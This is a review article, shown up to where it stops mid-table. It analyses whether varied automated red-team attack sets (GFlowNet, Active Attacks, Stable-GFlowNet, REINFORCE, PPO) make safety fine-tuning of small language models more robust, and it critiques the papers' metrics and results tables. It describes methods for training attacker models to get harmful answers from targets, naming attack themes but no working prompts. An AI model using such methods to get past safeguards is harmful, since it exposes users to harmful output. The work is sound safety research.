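# Whether diverse red-team attack sets make safety fine-tuning more robust

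## How models are fine-tuned on attacks, and how variety and robustness are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from huge collections of text, and some of what they learn is harmful, such as how to forge a document or insult a minority. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests, but a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Red-teaming is the search for the wordings that succeed, so that they can be found before the public finds them. People first did this by hand. Developers can now have a second language model write thousands of attacks at a time, and then fine-tune the first model (train it a little further) to refuse them.

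Automated attackers tend to repeat the same attack. Fine-tuning on a thousand different attacks plausibly teaches a model more than fine-tuning on a thousand near-copies of one. Checking this requires measuring how different the attacks are and testing the model on attacks that were not in its training data, both of which are harder than they sound.

### From attack to refusal

The attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model, which the developers want to protect (some papers call it the victim), answers it. A third model, the judge, is a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. It reads the prompt and answer together and outputs a probability that the answer is harmful. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge and counts an answer as harmful if that probability is above 0.5. Because the target's answers vary from one try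 to the next, it draws five per prompt and averages the scores. The score is also the attacker's reward, so training shifts the attacker towards prompts that scored well. Any prompt that scores above a set threshold goes into the attack set.

Each attack then needs a safe answer to go with it. Often the target writes its own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, put the words "Refuse answering to the following instruction" in front of every attack and keep whatever the target produces. With N attack prompts x₁ to x_N and their refusals z₁ to z_N, fine-tuning adjusts the target's parameters φ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the refusals:

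$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\phi\left(z_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, z_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here z_{i,t} is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of refusal i, which has T_i tokens, and p_φ is the probability the target assigns to that token given the attack prompt and the refusal's earlier tokens. A pair adds 4.6 to the sum if the target assigns the whole refusal a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

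The formula counts every near-copy of a prompt again in the average, so a collapsed attack set acts like a small, heavily weighted one. Once the target model refuses the repeated prompt, it learns little more from most of the set. The formula also includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Researchers therefore test separately for over-refusal.

Yun and colleagues run 200 training steps with 1,024 prompts per step, so the model trains on a set of 1,024 prompts about 200 times. Like Lee and colleagues, they use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

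Papers differ in which prompts they include in the fine-tuning set. Lee and colleagues take 1,024 prompts from each attacker and don't describe filtering them for success. One of their attackers found no effective attack against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, but they still fine-tuned a copy of Gemma on its prompts. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) even out the numbers by duplication. When a method yields few successful attacks, they copy those attacks until the set holds roughly 900. One of their methods had 79 successes in one comparison, which would mean about eleven copies of each.

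Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw an answer the judge classifies as harmful. The defence rate is 100% minus this. Both figures depend on the judge's accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier, their attacker learned to write prompts that scored as high as 0.96 even though the target had politely declined. Llama Guard's scores for the same exchanges were near zero. Yun and colleagues list a plain question about how doctors treat tetanus among their successful attacks, because their judge classifies it as specialised advice. Their target's answers also stop at 30 tokens, so the judge has only the first sentence or two to assess.

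### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose an attacker has found one prompt with a reward of 0.95 and another with 0.94. Always writing the first earns 0.95 on average, while alternating between them earns 0.945. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average, so it pushes the attacker to drop the second prompt, even if that prompt exploits a different weakness. Variety tends to vanish even when researchers add the usual penalty for drifting away from normal language, which in theory leaves the best attacker with some variety. Kwon and colleagues trained an attacker with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and about 92% of its 1,024 prompts succeeded, but they included only three distinct attacks.

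There are several remedies:

- Novelty rewards pay the attacker extra for a prompt unlike the ones it has already written.
- GFlowNets train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that the two prompts above would turn up almost equally often.
- Archives, as in the method Rainbow Teaming, keep a grid of attack styles and topics and fill it by mutating earlier prompts.

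Yun and colleagues extend the GFlowNet approach with Active Attacks, which fine-tunes the target at intervals during the search. Old attacks then stop earning a reward, so a new attacker has to find different ones.

### Three ways to count variety

Average cosine distance is the oldest measure of variety used here. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 for identical prompts and around 1 for unrelated ones. Averaging this distance over all pairs gives a score for the whole set.

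Average pairwise distance can score a repetitive set of prompts higher than a varied one. A set made of two unrelated prompts, each copied 512 times, scores 0.50, because about half of all pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0. The attacker that Kwon and colleagues built scored 0.48, although by their count it had found 134 distinct attacks.

Yun and colleagues had a different complaint. They noticed that a GFlowNet attacker could score fairly well on cosine distance while the sample prompts they looked at all asked how to find out where somebody lives. They therefore proposed categorical distance. Llama Guard 2 sorts harms into 11 categories, such as privacy, hate and violent crimes, and Yun and colleagues add a twelfth for prompts that the judge does not find toxic. Two prompts in the same category have distance 0, two in different categories have distance 1, and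 the score is again the average over pairs. That average is the chance that two prompts drawn at random fall in different categories. If p_k is the share of prompts in category k, then

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Ten categories with a tenth of the prompts each give 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. A set with 90% of its prompts in one category and 10% in another gives 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and a set that lies wholly in one category gives 0. (Leaving out the pairs that match a prompt with itself changes these figures by about a thousandth of their value when there are 1,024 prompts.)

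Embedding distance and categorical distance can differ widely for the same pair of prompts. A request for help forging a cheque and a request for help breaking into a hospital's server share few words, and their embeddings may be far apart. Llama Guard 2 puts both under non-violent crimes, along with arson and drug dealing, so their categorical distance is 0. Conversely, two prompts that differ by a single noun in the same template can be close in embedding space but belong to different categories. Categorical distance is also weakened by counting ineffective prompts as a twelfth category. If half the prompts in a set are ineffective and the other half all concern privacy, the set scores 0.5, even though all its effective attacks are in one category.

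Kwon and colleagues instead count unique attacks. They discard the prompts that failed, group the rest by embedding similarity using greedy clustering, and take the number of clusters as the score. In the usual form of greedy clustering, the program goes through the prompts one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough and otherwise starting a new one. They set the similarity threshold at 0.7.

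Because it leaves out failures, this count is probably the most useful of the three for choosing an attack set, but it mixes variety with strength. An attacker with 38 successful prompts cannot have more than 38 unique attacks. That was the position of Rainbow Teaming in one of the comparisons Kwon and colleagues ran, where it had 33. On average cosine distance it scored 0.79, well ahead of the 0.48 for their own attacker. (Their main results give Rainbow Teaming a success rate of 66%, which nobody could square with 38 successes in 1,024. The smaller figure fits their remark that its success rate is low.)

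The number of unique attacks also depends on the clustering method. With greedy clustering, a plain GFlowNet attacker had 15 unique attacks and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that reasons before it writes, had 78. On the same prompts, with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and discards isolated ones, the GFlowNet had 18 and Jailbreak-R1 had 8. The attacker built by Kwon and colleagues ranked first with both methods, so their main claim does not depend on the clustering method, but a ranking of the other attackers would.

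### The cross-attack test

To compare how well attack sets protect a model, researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the target on each method's attacks, then attack every copy with every method. The figures below are invented attack success rates. Method P is a collapsed attacker, Q is a varied one, and R hardly ever succeeds.

| Copy of the target | Attacked by P | Attacked by Q | Attacked by R |
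|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 95% | 80% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on P | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on Q | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on R | 90% | 75% | 0% |

The diagonal values (1%, 4%, 0%) are low, as expected, because each copy is tested on the attack method it was trained on. Q's attacks still succeed 60% of the time against the copy trained on P's attacks, while P's attacks succeed only 6% of the time against the copy trained on Q's.

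Q's advantage over P in this made-up case does not settle whether variety protects. The advantage cannot come from a higher success rate, because P's prompts succeed more often than Q's before fine-tuning, but Q's prompts might cover topics or phrasings that P's don't. Comparing Q with R is much less informative, because Q's attacks are both more varied and far more effective. R's column is nearly useless as a test because the target already resisted R's attacks before fine-tuning.

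That last problem affects averages. Yun and colleagues summarise each copy by its mean defence rate over six methods, but their targets already had a defence rate of about 98% against two of the six without fine-tuning. Those two methods raise every copy's average and narrow the gaps between copies. Yun and colleagues also use a ratio, the success rate of A's attacks on the copy tuned against B divided by the success rate of B's attacks on the copy tuned against A. In the table, with Q as A, this is 60 / 6, or 10. If the 6% fell to 0.6%, the ratio would rise to 100 even though the copy tuned on Q, already quite safe, would be only slightly safer in practice, so the raw percentages are a better guide.

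### What "held-out" can mean

A held-out attack is one the developers did not use in fine-tuning. Papers use this term, or words like "unseen", for tests that vary widely in difficulty.

The easiest test takes a target fine-tuned on 1,024 prompts from one attacker and tests it on a new batch from the same attacker. If the attacker has collapsed, the new batch will be nearly the same as the training batch. Lee and colleagues do not specify whether they drew new prompts for the diagonal of their grid, where the training and test attackers are the same. If they reused the training prompts, those results would measure little more than memorization.

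The rest of the grid uses attacks from another generator, which is a fairer test, but the generators are often closely related. Lee and colleagues start nearly all their attackers from the same small model, GPT-2, and warm them up on the same 3,003 toxic prompts before applying the different methods. Kwon and colleagues include a wider range of generators, such as Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming, but they also add the warm-up prompts to every copy's fine-tuning data.

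Another attack family means a different kind of trick. Yun and colleagues' attackers write requests of at most 20 tokens. Other attacks use elaborate role-play, conversations that gradually turn harmful, or strings of apparent gibberish that a program has optimised by swapping tokens. A target could refuse every short request in the grid and still comply with one of these.

An adaptive attacker searches for new attacks against the model after fine-tuning. The standard grid does not include this search, because its attackers were trained against the target before fine-tuning. Active Attacks restarts its attacker against a partly hardened target several times during training, but Yun and colleagues report defence rates on prompts already gathered, not on prompts from a new search against the finished model. An adaptive attacker is closest to what a model faces after release, when people can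 keep trying.

### Three explanations

Lee and colleagues attribute the robustness to variety itself, on the grounds that a model that has learned to refuse many different attacks is better able to refuse new ones. A rival explanation is that varied attack sets tend to contain more attacks that work, and that the number and strength of these attacks, rather than their variety, make the model more robust. The attack set may also matter less than the training method, because how well refusals generalize to new prompts depends mostly on what the training rewards and which parts of the model it changes.

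## The view that varied attacks teach broader resistance

Lee and colleagues, Yun and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues all built attackers that avoid repeating themselves, and they give much the same reason. Harmful prompts fall into many regions, each a group of prompts that exploit the same weakness in the target model, such as requests for a stranger's home address. (The papers call a region a mode because it forms a peak in the attacker's reward.) Safety fine-tuning mainly lowers the attacker's reward in the regions that the attack set covers, so a developer limited to 1,024 prompts should spread them over as many regions as possible.

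A toy calculation shows where the gain would come from. Suppose the public's attacks fall equally into K regions and all succeed before fine-tuning. Suppose also that n_k training prompts from region k leave a share e^(−n_k/c) of that region's attacks working, where the constant c reflects how many examples a region needs. The attack success rate after fine-tuning is then

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-n_k/c}$$

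With eight regions and c = 50, putting all 1,024 prompts into one region leaves S at 87.5%, because the other seven regions remain fully vulnerable. Putting 128 prompts into each region lowers S to 7.7%. Spreading the prompts works better because, after the first hundred in a region, the next nine hundred reduce S very little.

The calculation assumes that a modest number of examples can protect a region. If the model needed 200 examples before it changed, 128 per region would achieve nothing, and the developer would do better to concentrate on five regions. The calculation also assumes that learning to refuse requests for home addresses doesn't help the model refuse requests about explosives. If what the model learned in one region carried over freely to others, a collapsed attack set would protect it as well as a varied one.

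Beyond coverage, Yun and colleagues expect variety to help against "unforeseen attack strategies", which would include attacks from regions that no training prompt came from. For variety to help in this way, refusals have to spread far enough to fill the gaps between varied examples, but not so far that a single example would suffice. The experiments give some idea of how far refusals spread, but their results differ a lot.

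### One repeated prompt against many different ones

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Gemma-2b-it, each on 1,024 prompts from a different attacker, and then attacked every copy with all six attackers. The imitation attacker is GPT-2 trained to write prompts like those in public collections of toxic requests. The in-context attacker is GPT-2 prompted with five such requests as examples. REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning algorithm) and PPO + Novelty learn from the judge's score, and PPO + Novelty also receives a reward for novelty. The other two are a plain GFlowNet and the team's own method, GFlowNet + MLE.

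Lee and colleagues added maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) because the plain GFlowNet's reward is unbalanced. That reward multiplies a term for harmfulness by the probability that a reference language model assigns to the prompt. The probability term discourages gibberish, but it also penalises long or unusual sentences. Two of their examples are a short request to disrupt a pharmacy's work and a longer, clumsier one about forging credit card rewards. The judge scores them almost equally, but their log-probabilities are about −26 and −83, so a GFlowNet that matched its reward exactly would generate the first more than 10²⁴ times as often as the second.

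The MLE stage drops these weights. Lee and colleagues keep the prompts from the GFlowNet stage that passed a harmfulness threshold and a loose probability threshold, then train a new attacker to imitate all of them equally. This raised the share of prompts that work on Gemma from 12% to 85%.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Copy fine-tuned on | Imitation | In-context | REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | GFlowNet | GFlowNet + MLE |
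|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.94 | 18.31 | 98.45 | 0.00 | 11.57 | 85.16 |
| Imitation | 0.47 | 18.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.93 | 92.27 |
| In-context | 0.45 | 15.18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.82 | 82.50 |
| REINFORCE | 0.27 | 17.21 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.09 | 81.09 |
| PPO + Novelty | 18.31 | 0.39 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.57 | 85.16 |
| GFlowNet | 0.45 | 17.68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.13 | 88.07 |
| GFlowNet + MLE | 0.02 | 1.68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.74 | 3.75 |

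The copy tuned on GFlowNet + MLE attacks allows 1.68% of the in-context attacks, 0.74% of the plain GFlowNet attacks and 3.75% of the GFlowNet + MLE attacks. The other five copies allow 81% to 92% of the GFlowNet + MLE attacks, about as many as the original model.

The REINFORCE row is the best evidence here for the coverage argument. REINFORCE had collapsed to almost a single prompt, which worked 98% of the time, more often than the GFlowNet + MLE prompts did. Fine-tuning on it hardly changed Gemma's response to anything else, so a high success rate is not enough to teach broader resistance. Lee and colleagues also tried each attacker's prompts on ten other models. The REINFORCE prompt worked on Mistral-7B and failed on the other nine, including a later version of the same small Gemma. The GFlowNet + MLE prompts worked on all ten, between 23% and 77% of the time. REINFORCE had apparently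 found a quirk of one model, and fixing that doesn't teach the model much about harmful requests in general.

Much of the rest of the table is less informative than it looks. Lee and colleagues claim that their copy is the most robust to other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, but two of those three attackers score zero against every copy. The PPO + Novelty attacks didn't work even before fine-tuning, and the REINFORCE prompt stopped working after any fine-tuning, even on unrelated prompts. Only the plain GFlowNet is left for comparing the copies, and the winning method used its discoveries as training data.

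There are also some odd cells. In the PPO + Novelty row, the imitation and in-context figures look transposed, since every other copy has a low number in the first column and a higher one in the second. The two GFlowNet figures in that row repeat the untuned model's to the second decimal. Either fine-tuning on those prompts changed nothing, or somebody pasted in the wrong numbers. (The untuned figures are shaky too: the paper's appendix gives 14.99% and 26.71% for the imitation and in-context attackers, well above the main text's.)

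A bigger problem for the coverage argument is that the copy of Gemma fine-tuned on plain GFlowNet attacks still allows 11.13% of them, compared with 11.57% before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning protects the regions covered by the training attacks, this copy should have improved at least there. It barely did, probably because Gemma already refused nearly nine in ten of those prompts, which left little to learn from them. Only the GFlowNet + MLE set in this experiment is both varied and effective, so the effects of variety and effectiveness can be separated only by comparing it with REINFORCE.

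### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues argue that even a GFlowNet settles into the easy regions. Once it has found prompts that earn a high reward, its training has plenty to work with, and it rarely reaches the places where rewards are harder to find. Active Attacks changes the target instead of the attacker's objective. The procedure runs for 5,000 training steps:

1. A GFlowNet attacker searches for 1,000 steps, and every prompt whose score passes the threshold goes into a growing collection.
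2. The target writes refusals to the collected prompts, and the program fine-tunes it on them. Prompts in the regions found so far now earn little.
3. The program resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties its memory of rewarded prompts, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same places.
4. The new attacker searches the partly hardened target, and the cycle repeats until five attackers have had a turn.

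Finally, Yun and colleagues train one more attacker to imitate the prompts collected from all five, then draw the final 1,024 prompts from it. They use this pooled set for the final fine-tuning because training the target on one region after another might introduce a bias from the order. The extra rounds of fine-tuning add about 6% to the computing time. Variety rose from round to round and levelled off by the fifth.

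The method depends on fine-tuning protecting the target mainly against attacks similar to those it was trained on. If fine-tuning on the first attacker's prompts had taught the target to refuse everything, the second attacker would have found no successful attacks. Later attackers did find new kinds of attack, so the target was still vulnerable to some attacks, at least in the early rounds.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every reinforcement learning method had the same number of queries to the judge. The table shows defence rates in percent (higher is safer), averaged over the four targets and three runs. It leaves out the columns for imitation and in-context attacks, which every copy blocked at least 98% of the time, but the overall mean includes them.

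| Copy fine-tuned on | REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 39.6 |
| In-context | 28.2 | 51.0 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 52.3 |
| Imitation | 35.3 | 51.9 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 55.8 |
| REINFORCE | 100.0 | 83.0 | 62.9 | 45.0 | 81.5 |
| PPO + Novelty | 86.6 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 82.9 |
| GFlowNet | 93.4 | 83.6 | 97.9 | 71.9 | 91.0 |
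| Active Attacks | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

In this table, GFlowNet means the full two-stage method from Lee and colleagues, including the imitation stage. It is a much stronger baseline than the plain GFlowNet in the grid, and its attacks succeeded against the untuned targets 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for Active Attacks. Fine-tuning on the Active Attacks set still gave better protection, which supports the coverage argument. Yun and colleagues also added the retuning and resetting to REINFORCE and to PPO + Novelty, and each became a stronger attacker than its ordinary version.

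The REINFORCE row fits this view less well. Sample prompts from this attacker are almost all versions of "How to gain access to a secure network," yet fine-tuning on its attacks raised the defence rate against GFlowNet attacks from 3.5% to 62.9%, and against Active Attacks from 11.3% to 45.0%. Refusals must therefore sometimes spread well beyond the kind of prompt used in training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, fine-tuning on one repeated prompt had almost no effect on other attacks. The results may differ because a plain question about breaking into a network resembles other harmful requests, whereas a prompt that exploits a quirk of one model doesn't. The teams also used different targets and attackers, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

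One cell in the full results for gemma-3-4b-it fits the coverage argument. The copy fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks has an average defence rate of 66.67% against PPO + Novelty attacks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points, which is only possible if two runs scored 100% and one scored 0%. The untuned model's results imply that the attacker found almost nothing that worked in one run, so only the other two tested the copy's protection. The GFlowNet copy seems to have blocked every attack in one of those and none in the other. A collapsed attacker's prompts all come from roughly one region, which a copy may cover or miss. The copy fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts blocked every attack in all three runs.

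Yun and colleagues draw most attention to a pair of figures: attacks from Active Attacks succeed 31.28% of the time on the copy tuned on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeed 0.07% of the time on the copy tuned on Active Attacks. They describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, and the abstract that Yun and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps both numbers. The pair matches the results for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The other three look like this:

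| Target | Active Attacks prompts on the GFlowNet copy | GFlowNet prompts on the Active Attacks copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| gemma-3-4b | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

The ratio is about 40 on gemma, about 120 on Mistral and undefined on Llama, where the denominator is zero. The gap in percentage points is more useful because it is much steadier, between 24 and 31 on all four targets. Individual runs still varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points for the 31.28% figure.

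The method itself partly explains the direction of the gap, too. The first of the five attackers in Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet attacker searching an unmodified target, so the final collection probably contains many of the attacks that the GFlowNet baseline finds. When the Active Attacks copy blocks GFlowNet prompts, it is mostly refusing prompts close to its own training data. The result shows that the larger collection covers the smaller one, but it provides little evidence about unforeseen attacks.

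### Reusing the attacks on larger models

Running the search against a large model takes a lot of compute, so Yun and colleagues also used the attack sets gathered on Qwen2.5-1.5B to fine-tune nine other models, up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives mean defence rates in percent over the same range of attackers.

| Model fine-tuned | In-context | REINFORCE | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
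| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 71.8 | 61.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.1 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 45.2 | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 | 70.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 99.3 |
| gemma-3-4b | 84.6 | 83.4 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| gemma-3-12b | 88.4 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 99.2 |
| gemma-3-27b | 88.9 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 99.4 |

Active Attacks stays above 97% throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B the GFlowNet set does just as well, 99.7% against 99.3%, and Yun and colleagues don't explain why. On the other eight models the GFlowNet set is barely better than the in-context set, and on the three larger Qwen models it is 7 to 14 points worse, though the runs varied by about that much. This is surprising because hardly any of the in-context prompts worked on the source model, but it makes sense if the GFlowNet set was as narrow as its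 sample prompts about home addresses suggest.

Yun and colleagues give no defence rates for these nine models before fine-tuning, so the in-context column is the closest available baseline. The three gemma models already score about 85% or more in that column, which leaves less room for any attack set to improve them. The test prompts also came from attackers trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B, so none of the larger models faced an attacker that had searched for that model's weaknesses.

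### Similar success rates, different variety

Of the three studies, Kwon and colleagues' comes closest to comparing attack sets that differ in variety but not in success rate. Their attacker, Stable-GFlowNet, fixes a training problem in the ordinary GFlowNet. A GFlowNet should write each prompt y with probability π(y) = R(y)/Z, where R(y) is the prompt's reward and Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. Z can't be computed directly, so the attacker has to learn an estimate of it during training. A bad estimate makes training unstable, and the attacker can get stuck on a few high-reward prompts.

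Kwon and colleagues get rid of Z by comparing prompts in pairs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(y_1,y_2) = \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z. If y₁ has twice the reward of y₂, the loss is zero exactly when the attacker is twice as likely to write y₁. An average loss of zero over random pairs makes π proportional to R, which is the goal of a GFlowNet. To see why, let f(y) = log π(y) − log R(y). The loss for a pair is then (f(y₁) − f(y₂))², and its average over random pairs is twice the variance of f. If the variance is zero, f is the same for every prompt, so π is a constant multiple of R.

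They also make the attacker skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the randomness of the target's answers could account for the difference. They replace the reference-model term that caused the pharmacy problem with a filter that removes the reward only if a prompt's seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. The filter made the largest difference, raising the ordinary GFlowNet's number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing pairs raised this to 108, and skipping close pairs raised it to 121. Measuring f against its average in each training batch worked nearly as well as comparing pairs, giving 106.

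Kwon and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tuned four copies of it. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate, with the number of unique attacks in brackets, averaged over three trials of 1,024 prompts. PPO + Curiosity is another version of PPO with a novelty reward. The table omits two attackers whose success rates never exceeded 0.6%.

| Attacker | Untuned | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
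|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 2.54% (21) | 0.52% (5) | 0.72% (7) | 0.94% (10) | 0.10% (1) |
| PPO | 91.70% (3) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0% (0) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0% (0) |
| PPO + Curiosity | 36.75% (4) | 0.10% (1) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0.03% (0.3) | 0% (0) |
| GFlowNet | 93.75% (18) | 4.69% (5) | 19.86% (8) | 64.13% (14) | 0.03% (0.3) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% (75) | 2.96% (30) | 0.26% (3) | 4.82% (6) | 0.55% (6) |
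| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11% (33) | 0.33% (3) | 0.46% (5) | 1.76% (18) | 0.23% (2) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% (134) | 22.53% (43) | 56.25% (88) | 83.24% (110) | 0.75% (7) |

GFlowNet attacks succeed 94% of the time on the untuned model and Stable-GFlowNet attacks 93%, but the Stable-GFlowNet set has over seven times as many unique attacks. Stable-GFlowNet attacks still succeed 22.53% of the time on the copy tuned against GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeed only 0.03% of the time on the copy tuned against Stable-GFlowNet attacks. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the Stable-GFlowNet set is more comprehensive and that the defence it produces generalises further. The asymmetry directly supports the first claim, but testing the second would require attacks from a source other than these two methods.

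Variety doesn't explain the whole table, however. Jailbreak-R1 found 75 unique attacks, Rainbow Teaming 33 and the GFlowNet 18. Yet Stable-GFlowNet's attacks get past the copy tuned on Jailbreak-R1's attacks 56% of the time and the copy tuned on Rainbow Teaming's 83% of the time, compared with 23% for the GFlowNet copy. The GFlowNet also found many more working prompts, which probably helps explain its copy's lower rate.

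The grid also lacks a copy tuned on PPO's attacks, which would have been the most useful one for testing the coverage argument. It would have shown how far refusals spread from a strong, collapsed attack set, and whether Yun and colleagues' REINFORCE result or Lee and colleagues' is more typical. Kwon and colleagues used PPO only as an attacker, and we can learn little from those tests because its success rate fell to practically zero on every copy, including the one tuned on Rainbow Teaming's prompts.

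### Attacks that came from neither method

When Yun and colleagues or Kwon and colleagues compare their method with a GFlowNet, each copy faces attacks from the other method. The method with the more varied attacks gains twice, since it trains its own copy on them and sets the rival copy a harder test. A fairer comparison takes two copies and attacks both with prompts from a third source. The published grids contain enough numbers to do this, and the varied sets still come out ahead:

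| Attacks from | Less varied copy | Success rate | More varied copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context (Lee and colleagues) | REINFORCE | 17.21% | GFlowNet + MLE | 1.68% |
| REINFORCE (Yun and colleagues) | GFlowNet | 6.6% | Active Attacks | 0.0% |
| PPO + Novelty (Yun and colleagues) | GFlowNet | 16.4% | Active Attacks | 0.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (Kwon and colleagues) | GFlowNet | 2.96% | Stable-GFlowNet | 0.55% |
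| Rainbow Teaming (Kwon and colleagues) | GFlowNet | 0.33% | Stable-GFlowNet | 0.23% |

The Jailbreak-R1 row is the most persuasive because this attacker has the least in common with the others. It is an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a range of targets, and Kwon and colleagues used it without retraining it on their own target. About 75 of its 1,024 prompts worked on the untuned model. About 30 still worked on the GFlowNet copy and 6 on the Stable-GFlowNet copy, even though the attack sets used to tune the two copies had almost the same success rate.

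These numbers are small, and the attacker was already weak against this target. The difference in the Rainbow Teaming row is roughly three prompts against two, which is negligible. The third-party gaps in Yun and colleagues' grid are larger, but the attackers are similar because they share a starting model and warm-up prompts. Variety therefore seems to help against attacks from another generator, by between a few points and about 16. The much larger gaps that the papers emphasise come from each method's own attacks.

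### Conditions common to all three experiments

The three grids are less independent than three separate papers suggest. Yun and colleagues closely follow the training and evaluation settings of Lee and colleagues, and the two papers share two authors. Kwon and colleagues in turn follow Yun and colleagues. All three teams warm up their attackers on the same two collections of toxic prompts. A flaw in the shared procedure would bias all the results in the same direction.

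The models in the grids are small, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The attacks are mostly short, undisguised requests. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts tend to be longer than the ordinary GFlowNet's, and Jailbreak-R1 places its requests in short scenarios, but every attack is a single message.

Every team also uses a version of Llama Guard as the judge, to reward the attackers and to grade the fine-tuned copies. If the judge wrongly counts a type of harmless answer as harmful, the attackers will learn to elicit it, the target will learn to refuse it, and the refusal will count as better protection in the grid. Kwon and colleagues checked their attacks with a different judge, ShieldGemma, and Stable-GFlowNet's success rate on the untuned model changed only from 92.6% to 93.6%. Yun and colleagues also trained an attacker with another judge. Neither team reports how the fine-tuned copies score under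 a second judge, which is the check needed for the protection results.

In all three grids, Yun and colleagues' averages include each copy's results against its own attacker. Removing these results lowers the GFlowNet copy's mean defence rate from 91.0% to 89.6% and the REINFORCE copy's from 81.5% to 77.8%. The Active Attacks copy stays at 99.7%, and the ranking doesn't change.

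## The view that strength and number of attacks explain the gains

The attackers that find the most varied working prompts also tend to find the most working prompts. When Lee and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with strong safety training, their GFlowNet attacker collected 9,021 prompts that passed its filters. PPO + Novelty collected none, even though its prompts were more varied by average cosine distance (0.85 against 0.68). Two sets of 1,024 attack prompts can therefore differ greatly in how many useful prompts they contain. On this view, the GFlowNet + MLE set made Gemma safer because most of its prompts worked, and its variety was a by-product of a better search.

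The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this. For each token of a refusal, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already assigns to the token. If the model was about to refuse anyway and gives the refusal's first word a probability of 0.99, the gradient has a size of 0.01. If the model was about to comply and gives that word 0.05, the size is 0.95, so the push towards refusing is 95 times stronger. An ineffective attack therefore mostly teaches the target model something it already does. (Some prompts fail as attacks because they are harmless. Pairing those with refusals does teach the model something, but it's the wrong lesson.)

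### Counting the attacks that work

Multiplying each success rate in Lee and colleagues' experiment by 1,024 gives the number of effective attacks in each set. Two of the counts are ranges because the paper's two tables disagree. The last two columns show how many attacks still work on the copy of Gemma tuned on each set. Two figures in the PPO + Novelty row look transposed in the paper and are swapped back here.

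| Attack set | Effective attacks | In-context attacks still working | Plain GFlowNet attacks still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 18.31% | 11.57% |
| PPO + Novelty | 0 | 18.31% | 11.57% |
| Imitation | 40 to 153 | 18.50% | 11.93% |
| GFlowNet | 118 | 17.68% | 11.13% |
| In-context | 188 to 274 | 15.18% | 10.82% |
| GFlowNet + MLE | 872 | 1.68% | 0.74% |
| REINFORCE | 1,008 | 17.21% | 11.09% |

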